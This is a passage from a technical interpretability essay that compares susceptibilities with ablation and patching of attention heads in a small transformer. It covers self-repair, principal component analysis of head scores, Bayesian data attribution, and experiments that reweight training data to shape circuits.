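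Standardizing makes this worse because it gives such a head's measured column, which consists of sampling noise, the same spread as every other column. The head would then appear to respond to particular tokens, but those tokens would probably change if the researchers ran new chains.

Few real heads help all tokens equally, but susceptibilities miss whatever part of a head's contribution is common to all tokens. If a head lowers the loss on nearly all text and lowers it slightly more on code, its susceptibilities reflect only the difference. Mean ablation can similarly miss part of a head's contribution, because it keeps the constant part of the head's output.

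### Gains and losses that cancel

Type B has an ablation delta of zero because the benefit and harm of removing the head are both 1, so they cancel. In general they cancel at d = −2g/h, and the replacement happens to lie there. Other displacements do change the loss on type B. Halving the head's strength (d = −0.5) lowers it by 0.25, and doubling the strength (d = 1) raises it by 2.

Running the head at both zero and double strength can separate slope from curvature. These two changes in strength are equal and opposite, so averaging the resulting changes in loss cancels the slope's contribution.

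| Type | Head removed | Head doubled | Average | Average minus 0.5 | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.005 |
| C | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.0025 |

The last two columns are proportional, with a factor of −0.01. If slopes are the main reason the two measures disagree in real networks, the averaged intervention should correlate with susceptibility much better than ordinary ablation does. The match would not be perfect, because scaling a head's output changes its weights along one direction while susceptibility covers all directions, and because removing the head entirely may be too large a change for the quadratic approximation. But the experiment needs only one extra run of the network per head and could rule out this explanation.

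Cancellation can also occur inside a head, as in the earlier example with two weights of 1.5 and −1.5. A head like this can have substantial susceptibilities even though its ablation deltas are zero on every token.

### A replacement close to the original

The ablation delta depends on d, so it is small when the replacement value is close to what the head would have produced anyway, even if the head is important. A token with g = 0 and h = 2 has a delta of 1 at d = −1 and of 0.0025 at d = −0.05. For type A, which has a steep slope, the delta falls from 2.5 to 0.10. The susceptibility doesn't depend on d, so it is the same at both values of d.

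This affects mean ablation most obviously. On text where a head behaves as it does on average, its mean activation is close to its original activation, so the ablation changes almost nothing. Patching from a second prompt can have the same problem, as with the previous-token heads and "Prior Use".

In practice, d also varies across tokens. Two tokens of type A with displacements of −1 and −0.1 have deltas of 2.5 and 0.205, although they depend on the head in the same way. Ablation deltas therefore depend on both how sensitive each token is and how far the ablation moved the head on that token. The second factor adds variation that no susceptibility could match.

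*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) makes the displacement explicit by assigning each replacement value a dose, which puts zero ablation and replacement with the dataset mean on a single scale. The dose varies across pairs of prompts because a fixed replacement value can be close to the head's usual range for one pair and far outside it for another. Reporting the dose beside each delta would let readers tell a head that does little from a head that the experiment barely changed.

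### Redundant heads

In each case so far, the head works alone. Often, however, several heads support the same prediction.

The simplest kind of redundancy needs no interaction between the heads. In the invented patent example, 1:6 adds 3 to the logit of "Art" and 1:7 adds 1. Removing 1:6 raises the loss by 1.26 and removing 1:7 raises it by 0.21, a total of 1.47, but removing both raises it by 2.10. The joint effect is larger because the loss flattens out once "Art" is likely, so either head can partly compensate for the removal of the other.

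The same flattening can reverse the sign of a susceptibility. Suppose the network gives a token probability 0.99 and one head adds 3 to its logit. Removing the head lowers the probability to 0.83 and raises the loss by 0.17, so the head helps predict the token. If we instead scale the head's output by 1 + v, the slope of the loss is −3 × 0.01 = −0.03 and the curvature is 9 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.09. In a network where the average curvature is 1, with the settings of the example, the susceptibility is about +0.0046, which would usually be read as the head suppressing the token. Several heads that agree on a token can make the network confident, and confident predictions have little curvature, so the positive score partly reflects the network's confidence.

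In deeper networks, later components can also compensate for the loss of an earlier one, which researchers call self-repair. Most of the evidence comes from GPT-2 small and sentences like the one about John and Mary, where heads called name movers copy the right name into the prediction. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures one backup head, numbered 10,6. In the intact network, this head gives 0.29 of its attention to the right name but adds only 0.07 to the logit difference between the two names. After the main name movers are removed, it adds 0.21, while the contribution of a randomly chosen comparison head stays near zero.

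A backup that becomes active only after a large change affects the two measures differently. Suppose that in the one-weight example a backup takes over once the main head has lost half its strength, at v = −0.5. Zero ablation sets v = −1, well past that point, so the backup compensates and the delta is small. The posterior has a standard deviation of 0.32, and only about 6 per cent of it lies below −0.5. Nearly all the draws therefore reflect the token's loss without the backup, so the main head can have a clear susceptibility but a negligible ablation delta.

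The backup itself could also show up in susceptibilities. Head 10,6 already reads the right word, so changing its output weights should change the prediction even though its present contribution is tiny. Ablating it in the intact network would remove only that contribution of 0.07. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* describes how Gong and colleagues find backups by intervention instead. They remove the main heads first, then measure how much the effect of ablating each remaining head has grown.

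Compensation can also come from heads that stop opposing a prediction. A copy-suppression head lowers the probability of a word that earlier heads are about to copy from the text. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, one by one from the Pythia model with 410 million weights. As the retrieval heads contributed less, backup heads contributed more and copy suppression weakened. After the tenth removal, almost no suppression was left, so weakening it further could compensate for little more. The effect of ablating a given retrieval head must therefore depend on how many of the others have already been removed.

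The two kinds of compensation seem to work through different routes. In a second experiment, the researchers kept the retrieval heads running but removed their direct contribution from the input of selected later heads. The copy-suppression heads' contribution increased, as one would expect if they oppose what they read directly. The backup heads' contribution changed little or fell slightly, although it had risen after full ablation.

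*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that much apparent repair is present before any intervention. On its account, the opposing heads are counterweights that constantly push against the main heads, and removing a main head takes away what they respond to. Of the heads it could test on the name task, seven followed its predicted relation between dose and response, and all seven were counterweights. It cites a finding by Oskin that, across 18 models, the total push against the predicted token was a median of seven times the push for it.

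If that is right, ablation and susceptibility should agree more often when there is a counterweight than when there is a dormant backup. Suppose a main head adds 3 to a logit and a counterweight always subtracts two thirds of what the main head adds. Removing the main head lowers the logit by 1. A small change in the main head's weights also passes through the counterweight, so its effect is a third of what it would otherwise be. Both measures therefore reflect the net effect. To measure the full 3, a researcher has to hold the counterweight at its original output during the ablation.

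Baker and colleagues mention that self-repair hides the effects of ablation. But self-repair can explain little about the second-layer heads of their transformer, because there is no later layer to compensate for the ablation. For those heads, any redundancy has to come from other heads in the same layer and from the flattening of the loss.

Redundancy can also make both measures miss components that matter. In the OR gate from Ji and colleagues, the output is a + b − ab, and both heads are at 1. Let x and y be their displacements from 1. Suppose half of the tokens need the gate and have loss x²y², while the rest are unaffected, so the population loss is ½·x²y². If only one head varies, the other's displacement stays at 0 and the loss doesn't change, so the ablation delta and the susceptibility of each head are zero. The first-layer heads of Pythia-1B behaved roughly like this gate at one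 checkpoint.

Both measures detect the gate when the two heads are treated as one component. Removing both heads raises the token's loss by 1. With nβ = 9 and γ = 1, their joint susceptibility is −0.0026, about half that of type B. The curvature formula still gives zero, because every second derivative of x²y² vanishes at the trained weights. The covariance is nonzero because the posterior spreads far enough for x and y to be away from zero at the same time. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) constructs a minimal example in which susceptibilities also detect a direction of error that the second derivatives miss.

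The quadratic derivation explains why slopes disappear, but it cannot describe how heads interact. Ji and colleagues prove a related limit for the Fisher information, which is that two models can have identical predictions and Fisher matrices at the trained weights while their components still interact differently under finite changes.

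## What the two measures say about the same heads

The one-weight model explains how susceptibility and ablation can disagree. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured both in the small transformer in *Studying Small Language Models with Susceptibilities*, an earlier version of *Structural Inference*. For single heads and single tokens, the two measures were almost unrelated. But when they analysed the susceptibilities of all the heads together, they recovered groups of heads already identified using attention scores and ablation.

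### One head at a time

Baker and colleagues compared the two measures on head 0:0 in the first layer and head 1:2 in the second, using computer code and mathematics problems as text. For each token, they computed the per-token susceptibility and the ablation delta under zero ablation. The two measures have opposite sign conventions, so perfect agreement would give a correlation of −1. The correlation was negligible for all four combinations of head and text. They also found no strong correlation between susceptibility and the original loss, so susceptibility doesn't simply track how hard each token is to predict.

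This test is narrow because it uses only one replacement value, zero, and because both heads are multigram heads, whose roles researchers know only roughly. The induction heads 1:6 and 1:7, or the bracket head 1:5, would have been better to test because researchers know in advance which tokens should depend on them.

Baker and colleagues examined head 1:4, another multigram head, on a passage of legal text, colouring each token first by its susceptibility, then by its ablation delta, then by its original loss. Repeated sequences stood out with positive susceptibilities, but the other two versions showed no discernible induction pattern. Baker and colleagues think that 1:4 suppresses the repeats, and that the other multigram heads in the second layer do too. On patent text, these heads have higher scores for induction tokens than for tokens in general. Their average scores also rise with context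 length, which fits this interpretation because longer texts contain more repeats.

If head 1:4 lowers the probability of a repeated token, removing it should raise that probability and produce a negative ablation delta. The effect could be too small to see if the induction heads already make the token very likely. But a token also gets a positive score without suppression if it depends on the head less than the average token does, and it can get one if the network predicts it with confidence.

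Head 1:6 casts doubt on the suppression reading. Its scores on the patent text also rise for induction tokens, though less than those of the multigram heads. Since 1:6 is one of the two heads that complete repeated pairs, it is unlikely to be suppressing them. Something common to many heads seems to raise these tokens' scores, whatever each head does.

### The direct effect on the logits

Baker and colleagues tested whether a head with a negative susceptibility for a token also increases that token's logit, as one might expect if negative susceptibility means that the head promotes the token.

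A head's output is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number that the head computes from the text. The network's last matrix converts each vector into an effect on every token's logit, which gives a table with a row for each token and a column for each of the head's internal numbers. For every head and token, the researchers compared the row's average with the token's average susceptibility over the contexts where it came next. The relation was very weak for all the heads, and the sign of the slope varied between heads, so they rejected the hypothesis.

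However, the row average is a poor measure of the direct effect. Suppose a head computes two numbers, both equal to 1 in some context, and the row for "Art" is (2, 1). The head adds 3 to the logit of "Art", and the row average is 1.5. If we reverse the signs of the first number and the vector it multiplies, the network computes the same function and the head still adds 3, but the row becomes (−2, 1) and its average becomes −0.5. Training leaves such signs arbitrary, so there was little reason to expect the row average to correlate with anything. A fairer test would use what each second-layer head adds to the logit of y in context x. The same measure would be incomplete for first-layer heads, because they also act through the second layer.

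### Eight heads at once

Principal component analysis finds the main ways in which the scores of several heads vary together. The eight columns of the standardized matrix that belong to one layer make each token a point in eight-dimensional space. The first principal component is the direction in which these points spread out most, and each later component is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. Each component accounts for a share of the total variance and has a loading for each head, which measures how strongly that head contributes to it.

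For two heads whose scores have a correlation of ρ, the first component is the sum of the scores and accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variance. The second is their difference and accounts for the rest. If ρ is 0.95, the second component accounts for only 2.5 per cent of the variance, even though it contains everything that distinguishes the two heads.

In the small transformer, the first principal component has similar loadings on all the heads. It accounts for 95.34 and 99.14 per cent of the variance in the two layers. For eight heads with equal pairwise correlation ρ, this share is (1 + 7ρ)/8, so these figures correspond to correlations of about 0.95 and 0.99. A token that scores high for one head nearly always scores high for the others in its layer.

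This limits what the comparison with ablation could have found. Each head's scores consist of the uniform part and the head's own part, which on average accounts for 4.66 per cent of the variance in one layer and 0.86 per cent in the other. If the ablation deltas matched the head's own part perfectly and were unrelated to the uniform part, their correlation with the full scores would be the square root of the own part's share, or about 0.22 and 0.09 in size. A negligible correlation is therefore compatible with good agreement on what is specific to the head. Testing for that agreement would require subtracting each token's average across the heads before comparing.

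### The induction circuit in the second component

The second component accounts for only 1.83 and 0.39 per cent of the variance, but its largest positive loadings in each layer are on the heads of the induction circuit. Baker and colleagues count the current-token head as part of this circuit. The three copies of the network trained from other random seeds gave the same result, although their circuits use different heads.

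| Network | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| Copy 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| Copy 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| Copy 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

The agreement is unlikely to be due to chance. There are 56 ways to choose three heads out of eight and 28 ways to choose two. Since the sign of a component is arbitrary, a random component would have the right heads at one of its two ends with probability 1/28 in the first layer and 1/14 in the second. For the original network alone, the probability of getting both layers right by chance is about 1 in 400. However, the textbook induction circuit has no current-token head, and the role of 0:5 is unsettled.

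The second component may be important despite its small share of the variance. The uniform component leaves 4.66 per cent of the variance unexplained in one layer and 0.86 per cent in the other, and the second component accounts for 39 and 45 per cent of those remainders, respectively. We would also expect a small share from a role that concerns few tokens. If one head departs from the others by one standard deviation on 2 per cent of the tokens, it adds about 0.02 to a total variance of 8, or 0.25 per cent.

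The timing also fits. In *Embryology*, Wang and colleagues put all sixteen heads into one matrix and tracked it through training. Among induction tokens, the second component's share of the variance rose from 2.3 to 6.4 per cent between steps 9,000 and 17,500, while the induction heads were forming. With both layers in one matrix, though, the loadings on this component are mostly positive in the first layer and negative in the second, so the main contrast is between layers. The heads in the circuit are the ones with the highest loadings within each layer.

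Baker and colleagues drew ten samples of 20,000 tokens from each data set to check that the components are stable, and found little variation. The samples all used the same SGLD chains. The copies of the network are a more useful check here, because each needs its own chains.

The third component partly matches the heads that ablation had linked to brackets, but this is weaker evidence. In the analysis of all sixteen heads, the third to sixth components account for 0.58, 0.33, 0.28 and 0.22 per cent of the variance, and Wang and colleagues see no clear reason to single out the third.

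A further analysis used whole data sets instead of tokens, with each row holding the sixteen susceptibilities to one data set at one point in training. The uniform component accounted for 85.78 per cent of the variance. A second component, which separated the multigram heads of the second layer from the induction heads, accounted for 10.76 per cent, and a third, with strong loadings on the induction heads, accounted for 1.63 per cent. The uniform share is probably lower because scores of opposite sign cancel when averaged over a data set. For example, on general web pages, the positive scores of head 0:0 add up to 128,026 and the negative ones to −130,095.

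The two methods agree about which heads belong together, at least for the induction circuit. Baker and colleagues expect this because two valid techniques should often lead to the same conclusions about a model. They add that their group had already separated multigram heads from induction heads by computing learning coefficients on different data sets, so the agreement isn't a complete surprise. The agreement doesn't justify reading a single score as a head's contribution to a single token, because even an induction head shares nearly all of the variation in its scores with the other heads.

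### Where the uniform component could come from

Wang and colleagues treat the uniform component as a finding about the network. All the heads broadly express tokens at one end of it and broadly suppress tokens at the other. Wang and colleagues suggest that this duality may be fundamental to how neural networks compute.

But the estimator might produce a uniform component. As shown earlier, each score contains an extra term, mostly the head's average excess loss, A_C, multiplied by a number that depends only on the token. If this term were the whole score, the standardized columns would be identical and the first component would account for all the variance.

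For correlations of 0.95 and 0.99 between heads, the shared term would have to vary from token to token about 4 and 10 times as much as the rest of the score. That is plausible because the covariance can't exceed the standard deviation of the head's excess loss times the standard deviation of the token's relative loss. In a quadratic bowl with k equally curved directions, the standard deviation of the excess loss is √(2/k) times A_C, or a tenth of A_C when k is 200. At that k, the shared term exceeds the largest possible covariance whenever freeing the whole network shifts the token's average relative loss by more than a tenth of its standard deviation over the head-only draws.

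Sampling error could add to the effect. The estimator uses the same whole-network draws for every head, so an error in a token's whole-network average shifts that token's score in the same direction for every head.

The tokens with the highest scores fit this account. They include "ength" after "wa" and "vel", "nces" after "differe", and "://" after "http", all of which are easy to guess from what comes before. The loss on such predictions can rise a lot when the whole network is disturbed, which makes the shared term positive. This is a more likely explanation than heads in both layers suppressing the end of "wavelength". The predictions are also confident, and their low curvature can make the score positive even without an effect from the estimator. However, the score does not correlate strongly with the original loss, which is evidence against the simplest version of either explanation,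 in which the score just measures how predictable a token is.

None of this has been tested. Baker and colleagues do not separate the two parts of the estimator. The uniform component accounted for 98.81 per cent of the variance across all sixteen heads at step 900 and 95.19 per cent at the end of training, but these figures don't distinguish between the two explanations. Heads that have not yet specialized should respond alike, and the shared term would produce the same pattern. Repeating the principal component analysis on the head-only covariances would show how much of the uniform component remains.

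### Two checks in other networks

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) compared susceptibilities with an intervention on activations in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*. Their network controls a mouse that has to reach a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. Its six components are three convolutional blocks, two fully connected layers and a final layer that chooses the move. They replaced the loss with regret, the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the agent earns, and used a tilt that gives more weight to one starting position.

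The researchers grouped starting positions by the direction of the mouse from the cheese. In one training run, the cheese was in the top-left corner 40 per cent of the time and in a random place otherwise. Early in training, mainly positions with the mouse to the right of the cheese or below it had sizeable susceptibilities. Positions with the mouse in other directions gained them later.

Elliott and colleagues then used activation steering to push the agent away from particular directions. The directions flagged by the susceptibilities were, on average, harder to steer away from. This links a measure based on weights to an intervention on activations, in a network very unlike the small transformer. But the comparison is between groups of inputs, so it doesn't show that replacing the output of a component with a large susceptibility has a large effect. In another check, the flagged directions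 had the lowest regret over the localized posterior. This check is less independent of the susceptibilities because it also relies on varying the weights.

In the other check, described earlier, Gordon and colleagues matched about half of their token groups in Pythia-14M to features of a sparse autoencoder. A feature counted as a match if it was unusually active on the group's tokens and had low activity on tokens from randomly chosen other groups. They caution that several features are normally active on one token, but their method puts each token in at most one group, so a token may match on only one of the patterns that explain it. The check supports the view that susceptibilities reflect real structure, but it is not evidence that they agree with patching, because neither side of the comparison involves an intervention.

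Gordon and colleagues also tested whether the groups from Pythia-14M persist in larger models. They linked tokens with similar scores and measured each group's conductance, which is roughly the share of its links that lead outside the group. In models with 31 million to 1.4 billion weights, the groups had conductances well below 1, while random sets of tokens had conductances close to 1.

The researchers remove the uniform component before forming the 510 groups, so the groups come from the small part of the variance that remains, and the doubts about the uniform component affect them much less. The small transformer's induction circuit appears in that same part.

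### An experiment that would settle the matter

The small transformer has only 16 heads, so computing both measures for every head on the same tokens is feasible. Baker and colleagues already have the susceptibilities, so the remaining work is mostly ablation, which takes little compute. Ablating all 16 single heads and all 120 pairs with three replacement values (zero, the mean and a resampled activation) takes 408 runs per text. Computing the susceptibilities takes 6,400, because each head has 400 draws.

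Joint susceptibilities would take the most compute, since each pair of heads would need its own chains. One could begin with the two previous-token heads, the two induction heads and the four pairs with one head of each type, then add a few pairs of multigram heads for comparison.

The analysis would need three versions of each susceptibility: the published estimator, the head-only covariance, and the published score minus the token's average across the heads. Comparing the scores from two of the four SGLD chains with those from the other two would show how reliable each version is, and that reliability limits how strongly the version can correlate with anything else. Applying the same principal component analysis to the matrix of ablation deltas could show whether ablation alone also yields a uniform component and an induction circuit.

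The most informative result would be the correlation for heads 1:6 and 1:7 on induction tokens. If removing the uniform component makes it strong, that component hid most of the agreement in the original comparison. If it becomes strong only after averaging the effects of removing a head and doubling its output, the slopes of the token losses are the main cause of the weak correlation. If it stays weak even then, the two measures respond to different properties of the same heads, and it remains unexplained why both find the induction circuit.

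## Whether a response to data is a causal fact about the network

A patching result is causal in the plain sense that someone changes an activation and the prediction changes. Researchers compute a susceptibility without changing any data, by calculating the covariance between two losses across draws of the weights. A sceptic can fairly object that a covariance calculated without an intervention cannot show that the data affected the head.

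The sceptic is right that a susceptibility does not establish that a prediction depends on a head, as type A in the one-weight model showed. But the covariance carries causal information about the data.

### How a covariance can predict an intervention

Covariances in observational data can mislead because an unmeasured cause may drive both quantities. With SGLD, the researcher generates all the variation by sampling weights from a distribution with a known formula, and every loss is a fixed function of the weights. The training data enter that formula only through the loss in the exponent, so changing the data changes the probability of each weight setting by a known factor.

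Elliott and Murfet give a version of the covariance identity for a finite training set. They attach a weight ρ to each training example, normally 1, and multiply that example's loss by it in the posterior. The rate at which the average of any quantity φ changes with the weight of example i is then

−β · Cov(φ, ℓ_i),

where ℓ_i is the loss on the example and β is the inverse temperature. The identity is exact for any posterior.

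Suppose a network has two equally probable weight settings and β is 1. The loss on example i is 1 in the first setting and 3 in the second, and the component loss is 0 and 0.2 respectively. The covariance is 0.1, so raising the example's weight from 1 to 1.1 should lower the average component loss from 0.1 to 0.09. Making the change directly leaves the second setting e^(−0.2), or 0.82, times as probable as the first. Its probability falls to 0.45 and the average component loss falls to 0.09, as predicted.

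So the covariance does predict how the posterior responds to an intervention on the data, provided that the tilt is small, since the identity gives only the rate of change at the original data. Conclusions about a network trained by gradient descent also require the assumption that the posterior is a good stand-in for training.

A further assumption is that the network stays in the same region of weights. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) splits the covariance of two losses into a part within each solution and a part between solutions. If the posterior has probabilities p and 1 − p for two solutions, the part between solutions is p(1 − p) times the product of the differences in average loss between them. If both average losses are 2 higher in one solution than in the other, this part is 1.0 when the solutions are equally probable and about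 0.04 when one has 99 per cent of the probability. Estimates from SGLD chains that start at the trained weights and never leave their solution do not include this part.

Elliott and Murfet's simulated magnet had the same problem. At low temperatures, the simulation got stuck with nearly all the spins pointing one way, so the covariances collapsed, although the full equilibrium includes both directions and has large covariances. They note that a network's localized posterior is similarly confined, so a susceptibility may badly understate the response when a small change in the data would push training towards a different solution.

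### The same covariance with a test example

Training data attribution aims to identify which training examples are responsible for a model's behavior. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu et al., 2025) measures the influence of a training example on a test example as minus the covariance of their losses over the localized posterior. The Bayesian influence function and the susceptibility therefore differ only in the quantity that responds to the data, which is the loss on the test example for the influence function and the component loss for the susceptibility.

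The classical influence function requires the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. That inverse does not exist when the loss is completely flat in some direction, so researchers add a constant to the diagonal. The Bayesian version needs no inverse. Its leading term is the classical formula, and its pull towards the trained weights plays the same role as the added constant.

Influence functions are easier to test by retraining, because the loss on a test example can be measured in a new network without matching its heads to those of the original. Kreer and colleagues retrained an image classifier with about 2 million weights on many random subsets of its data and correlated the actual losses on test images with the losses that each method predicted. Their Bayesian method performed as well as EK-FAC, the strongest approximation to the classical influence function, to within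 the margin of error, and both did better than two simpler methods. When they fine-tuned the 14-million-weight Pythia model, however, the Bayesian method did worse than EK-FAC, which they attribute to sampling being harder in language models.

The image result is good evidence that covariances over a localized posterior can predict the effects of retraining. It is weaker evidence for susceptibilities, because in the one-weight model the covariance between two individual losses depends mostly on their slopes, which drop out of a susceptibility. An influence function could therefore predict retraining well from slopes alone, even if the sampler estimated the curvature part poorly.

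Retraining also covers more than one standard. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) cites earlier work showing that influence calculations in practice often approximate something other than retraining with one example left out.

The covariance can also be interpreted without reference to training. Adam and colleagues distinguish provenance (which training data led to a behaviour) from functional coupling (which inputs are sensitive to the same changes in the weights). Functional coupling is a property of the trained network, so it does not depend on whether gradient descent resembles posterior sampling. Someone who doubts the causal interpretation can still use susceptibilities to describe which tokens and heads are sensitive to the same changes in the weights.

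### Choosing data to produce a structure

The most demanding test so far is to use susceptibilities to choose training data, train new networks on it and see what structures form. Wang and Murfet (2026) do this in *Patterning*. They start with a matrix X of each component's response to each token, so that a small change dq in the data changes the components' expected losses by nβ·X·dq. They then use the pseudo-inverse of X to find the smallest dq that produces a desired change. This calculation is unreliable for structures that respond weakly to the data. If a direction in X has strength 0.1 and sampling error makes it 0.11, the inverse changes from 10 to 9.1, whereas the same error at strength 1 changes the inverse by 0.01.

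They first targeted the induction circuit of the small transformer. Since the second principal component already links that circuit to induction tokens, the recipe reduces to reweighting tokens by their position on this component. They used the original trained network to score about 4,000 training steps' worth of text on it. Tokens scoring below −2 received a new weight in the training loss, those above 0 kept a weight of 1, and those in between received a proportionate weight between the two. A token with weight 0 still appears as context, but failing to predict it adds nothing to the loss. They trained four networks at each new weight for about 20,000 steps, repeating the scored text.

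| Weight of the selected tokens | Induction heads | Susceptibility of the heads to induction tokens | Variance share of the second component (one network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost none formed | about a tenth of normal | 0.98% |
| 1 | usually one, sometimes two | normal | 2.96% |
| 2 | formed earlier, with stronger attention scores | slightly higher, and rose sooner | 2.88% |
| 4 | formed earlier still, often three | slightly higher, and rose sooner | 2.16% |

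Each effect goes in the predicted direction, but this is a weak test of susceptibilities in particular, because almost any theory of learning predicts that a network will not develop induction heads if nothing rewards it for predicting repeats. Susceptibilities did provide the list of tokens, which nobody had to define in advance. Wang and Murfet report no comparison with tokens picked by the ordinary definition of an induction pattern, so it is unclear whether the scores add anything. The equation also predicts changes in the heads' expected component losses, but the paper reports attention scores and new susceptibilities instead.

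Training at weight 0 also had the side effect of somewhat changing the heads' susceptibilities to word endings, numbers and opening brackets. In a comparison of one network of each kind, the unmodified network had the lowest loss on the original data and the one trained at weight 0 had the highest.

The second experiment is more convincing because the prediction is less obvious. It uses small transformers that classify strings of up to 40 round brackets as valid or invalid. The training data leave out every invalid string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, such as "))((". A network can therefore classify all of its training data correctly either by checking the nesting or by only counting the brackets. Its accuracy on the omitted strings is near 1 if it learned to check nesting and near 0 if it learned to count.

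When two solutions fit the data equally well, the posterior favours the one with the lower learning coefficient, with odds of roughly n to the power of the difference, where n is the number of training strings. With 200,000 strings, a difference of 0.1 gives odds of 3.4 to 1. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for strings that would raise one solution's coefficient more than the other's. They computed susceptibilities to 1,024 strings in 30 existing networks, and compared the three networks that were most accurate on the omitted strings with the three that were least accurate.

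The scores implied that two kinds of invalid string would make the solutions more complex. "Almost nested" strings, which are valid except for two extra closing brackets at the end, would affect the nesting solution. "Almost equal" strings, whose counts of opening and closing brackets differ by two, would affect the counting solution. Wang and Murfet replaced some of the original invalid strings in the training data with newly generated strings of one kind or the other, and trained 100 networks on each version.

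| Training data | Learning coefficient of the nesting solution | Learning coefficient of the counting solution | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | rose substantially, as predicted | hardly changed, as predicted | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | fell sharply | fell slightly, though Wang and Murfet had expected a rise | 0.497 |

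All 100 networks learned to count when trained with the "almost nested" strings, though someone guessing without the scores might well expect those strings to teach nesting. The "almost equal" strings also moved the networks the intended way, but they did so by making nesting simpler rather than by making counting more complex, as intended. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a linear prediction. They had removed 67,100 of the 100,000 invalid strings and added four copies of each of 19,000 new ones.

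The susceptibilities correctly predicted which solution would gain in both cases, but they correctly predicted the change in each solution's coefficient in only one. The gap between the measured coefficients agreed with the outcome of training both times. However, these scores concern the loss when all the weights vary, and don't treat a single head as the component. The only evidence that susceptibilities of individual heads predict the effects of retraining is still the induction experiment.

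In two simpler experiments, Wang and Murfet edited the data by hand. Shortening long runs of spaces broke up a pattern in the susceptibilities that had ordered space tokens by how many spaces came before them. Adding runs of up to 50 closing curly brackets created a similar pattern for brackets. Data changes of this size clearly affect the susceptibilities, although Wang and Murfet did not use susceptibility scores to choose the edits.

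### Whether anyone checked by intervention

Wang and Murfet report no ablation or patching of the retrained networks. Their evidence on the induction heads consists of attention scores, which measure where a head attends but not whether its output affects the network's predictions. On the bracket task, accuracy on the omitted strings distinguishes the two rules well, but it doesn't identify the heads that implement them.

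Ablation would be most informative in the networks with three induction heads. If the heads are redundant, ablating them one at a time could make each look less important than the single head of an ordinary network, even though heavier weighting of induction tokens produced all three. Ablating all three together would show whether the circuit as a whole had become stronger.

### Objections from how networks are trained

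Gradient descent differs from posterior sampling because it produces one network by a particular path, while the posterior is a distribution over many networks. Wang and Murfet accept that the correspondence between the two is a hypothesis. They cite some theoretical and empirical support for it, and count their own results as further support. Lee and colleagues describe the same approach, which is to model training as idealized Bayesian learning, derive predictions, and test them on networks trained in the ordinary way.

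This is a reasonable defence because it can be judged by its predictions, but its strength depends on how surprising they are. So the result for "almost nested" strings is much stronger evidence than the disappearance of induction heads at weight 0.

When bracket networks are trained on identical data from different random starting points, some learn nesting and others learn counting. A causal claim about the data therefore has to concern the proportion of networks that learn each rule, and 100 training runs per data set suit such a claim. Kreer and colleagues classify their method as distributional data attribution, which predicts how the whole distribution of trained networks shifts. Patching doesn't require multiple training runs, because its results concern one network that already exists.

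The other objection is that a response measured near one checkpoint may be a poor guide to a full training run. Lee and colleagues provide the best evidence for this themselves. They trained a two-layer linear network to predict the features of objects such as dogs, sparrows and pines. It learned to separate animals from plants first, and mammals from birds later. Early in training, giving the dog example more weight improved the network's predictions for the sparrow, because both are animals. Later it made them worse, because the network now had to tell the two apart. A response measured at one stage of training can therefore have the opposite sign at another.

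They reply by measuring influence at many checkpoints, and they checked the estimates by retraining a toy network. Removing one example for the whole run changed the losses on other examples over time in a pattern similar to the estimated influence. Removing it only for a short window had the largest effect when the window fell at the peak of estimated influence. In language models, they find that influence between tokens also changes abruptly at known stages, but they did the retraining checks only in the toy network, and those checks measured losses on examples, not effects on components.

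Wang and Murfet's induction experiment is a partial reply of another kind. They scored tokens using one trained network, then reweighted the tokens accordingly from the first step of new training runs, and the circuit responded in the right direction. Scores from the end of training can therefore help influence its beginning, at least when the target is a prominent circuit and the reweighting is drastic. They hope eventually to adjust the data during training. Compute is an obstacle, since scoring the tokens took about 500 times as much compute as training the small transformer.

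### What each measure is for, and how to test it

Patching or ablating head 1:6 tests whether the network uses it to predict the second "Art" in the patent sentence, a dependence that a susceptibility can miss. Patching keeps every weight fixed, so it can't show how training on more text like this would change the head. The susceptibility estimates the effect of that training on the head's expected component loss. A change in that loss doesn't imply that the head would promote "Art" more strongly.

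The strongest objection to this division of labour is that ablation might predict the response to data as well as susceptibility does, or better. The one-weight model is a reason to take this seriously, because the slopes that dominate ablation also affect the response to a larger tilt.

One could decide between them by retraining with a focus on tokens where the measures disagree. For head 1:6, one would choose a group of tokens with strongly negative susceptibilities and ablation deltas near zero, a group with large deltas and susceptibilities near zero, and a control group with neither strongly negative susceptibilities nor large deltas. The groups should be equally common and equally hard to predict. If each makes up 2 per cent of the tokens, raising one group's weight in the loss from 1 to 1.5 tilts the data distribution by about 1 per cent.

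Before any training, one would run SGLD again on the reweighted data and measure the component loss of 1:6 on the original data. If its average did not change as the susceptibilities predict, the sampling would be at fault. One would then continue training the existing network on each reweighted data set, so that the head remains identifiable, and measure again. If the predictions held under SGLD but not after training, the failure would lie in the step from the posterior to gradient descent. If the tokens with large ablation deltas changed the head more than those with strongly negative susceptibilities, ablation would be the better predictor even of the effect of more data.

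The expected effects are small. If the average susceptibility of a group were −0.001, a 1 per cent tilt at nβ = 30 would change the expected component loss by 0.0003. The test would therefore need many repeated runs, and several sizes of tilt to show where the response stops being proportional. The last step would be to train networks from scratch and compare their heads by role. This would take far more than four networks per condition, because even unmodified networks differ in the heads they form.

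## How far each measurement moves the network from its trained state

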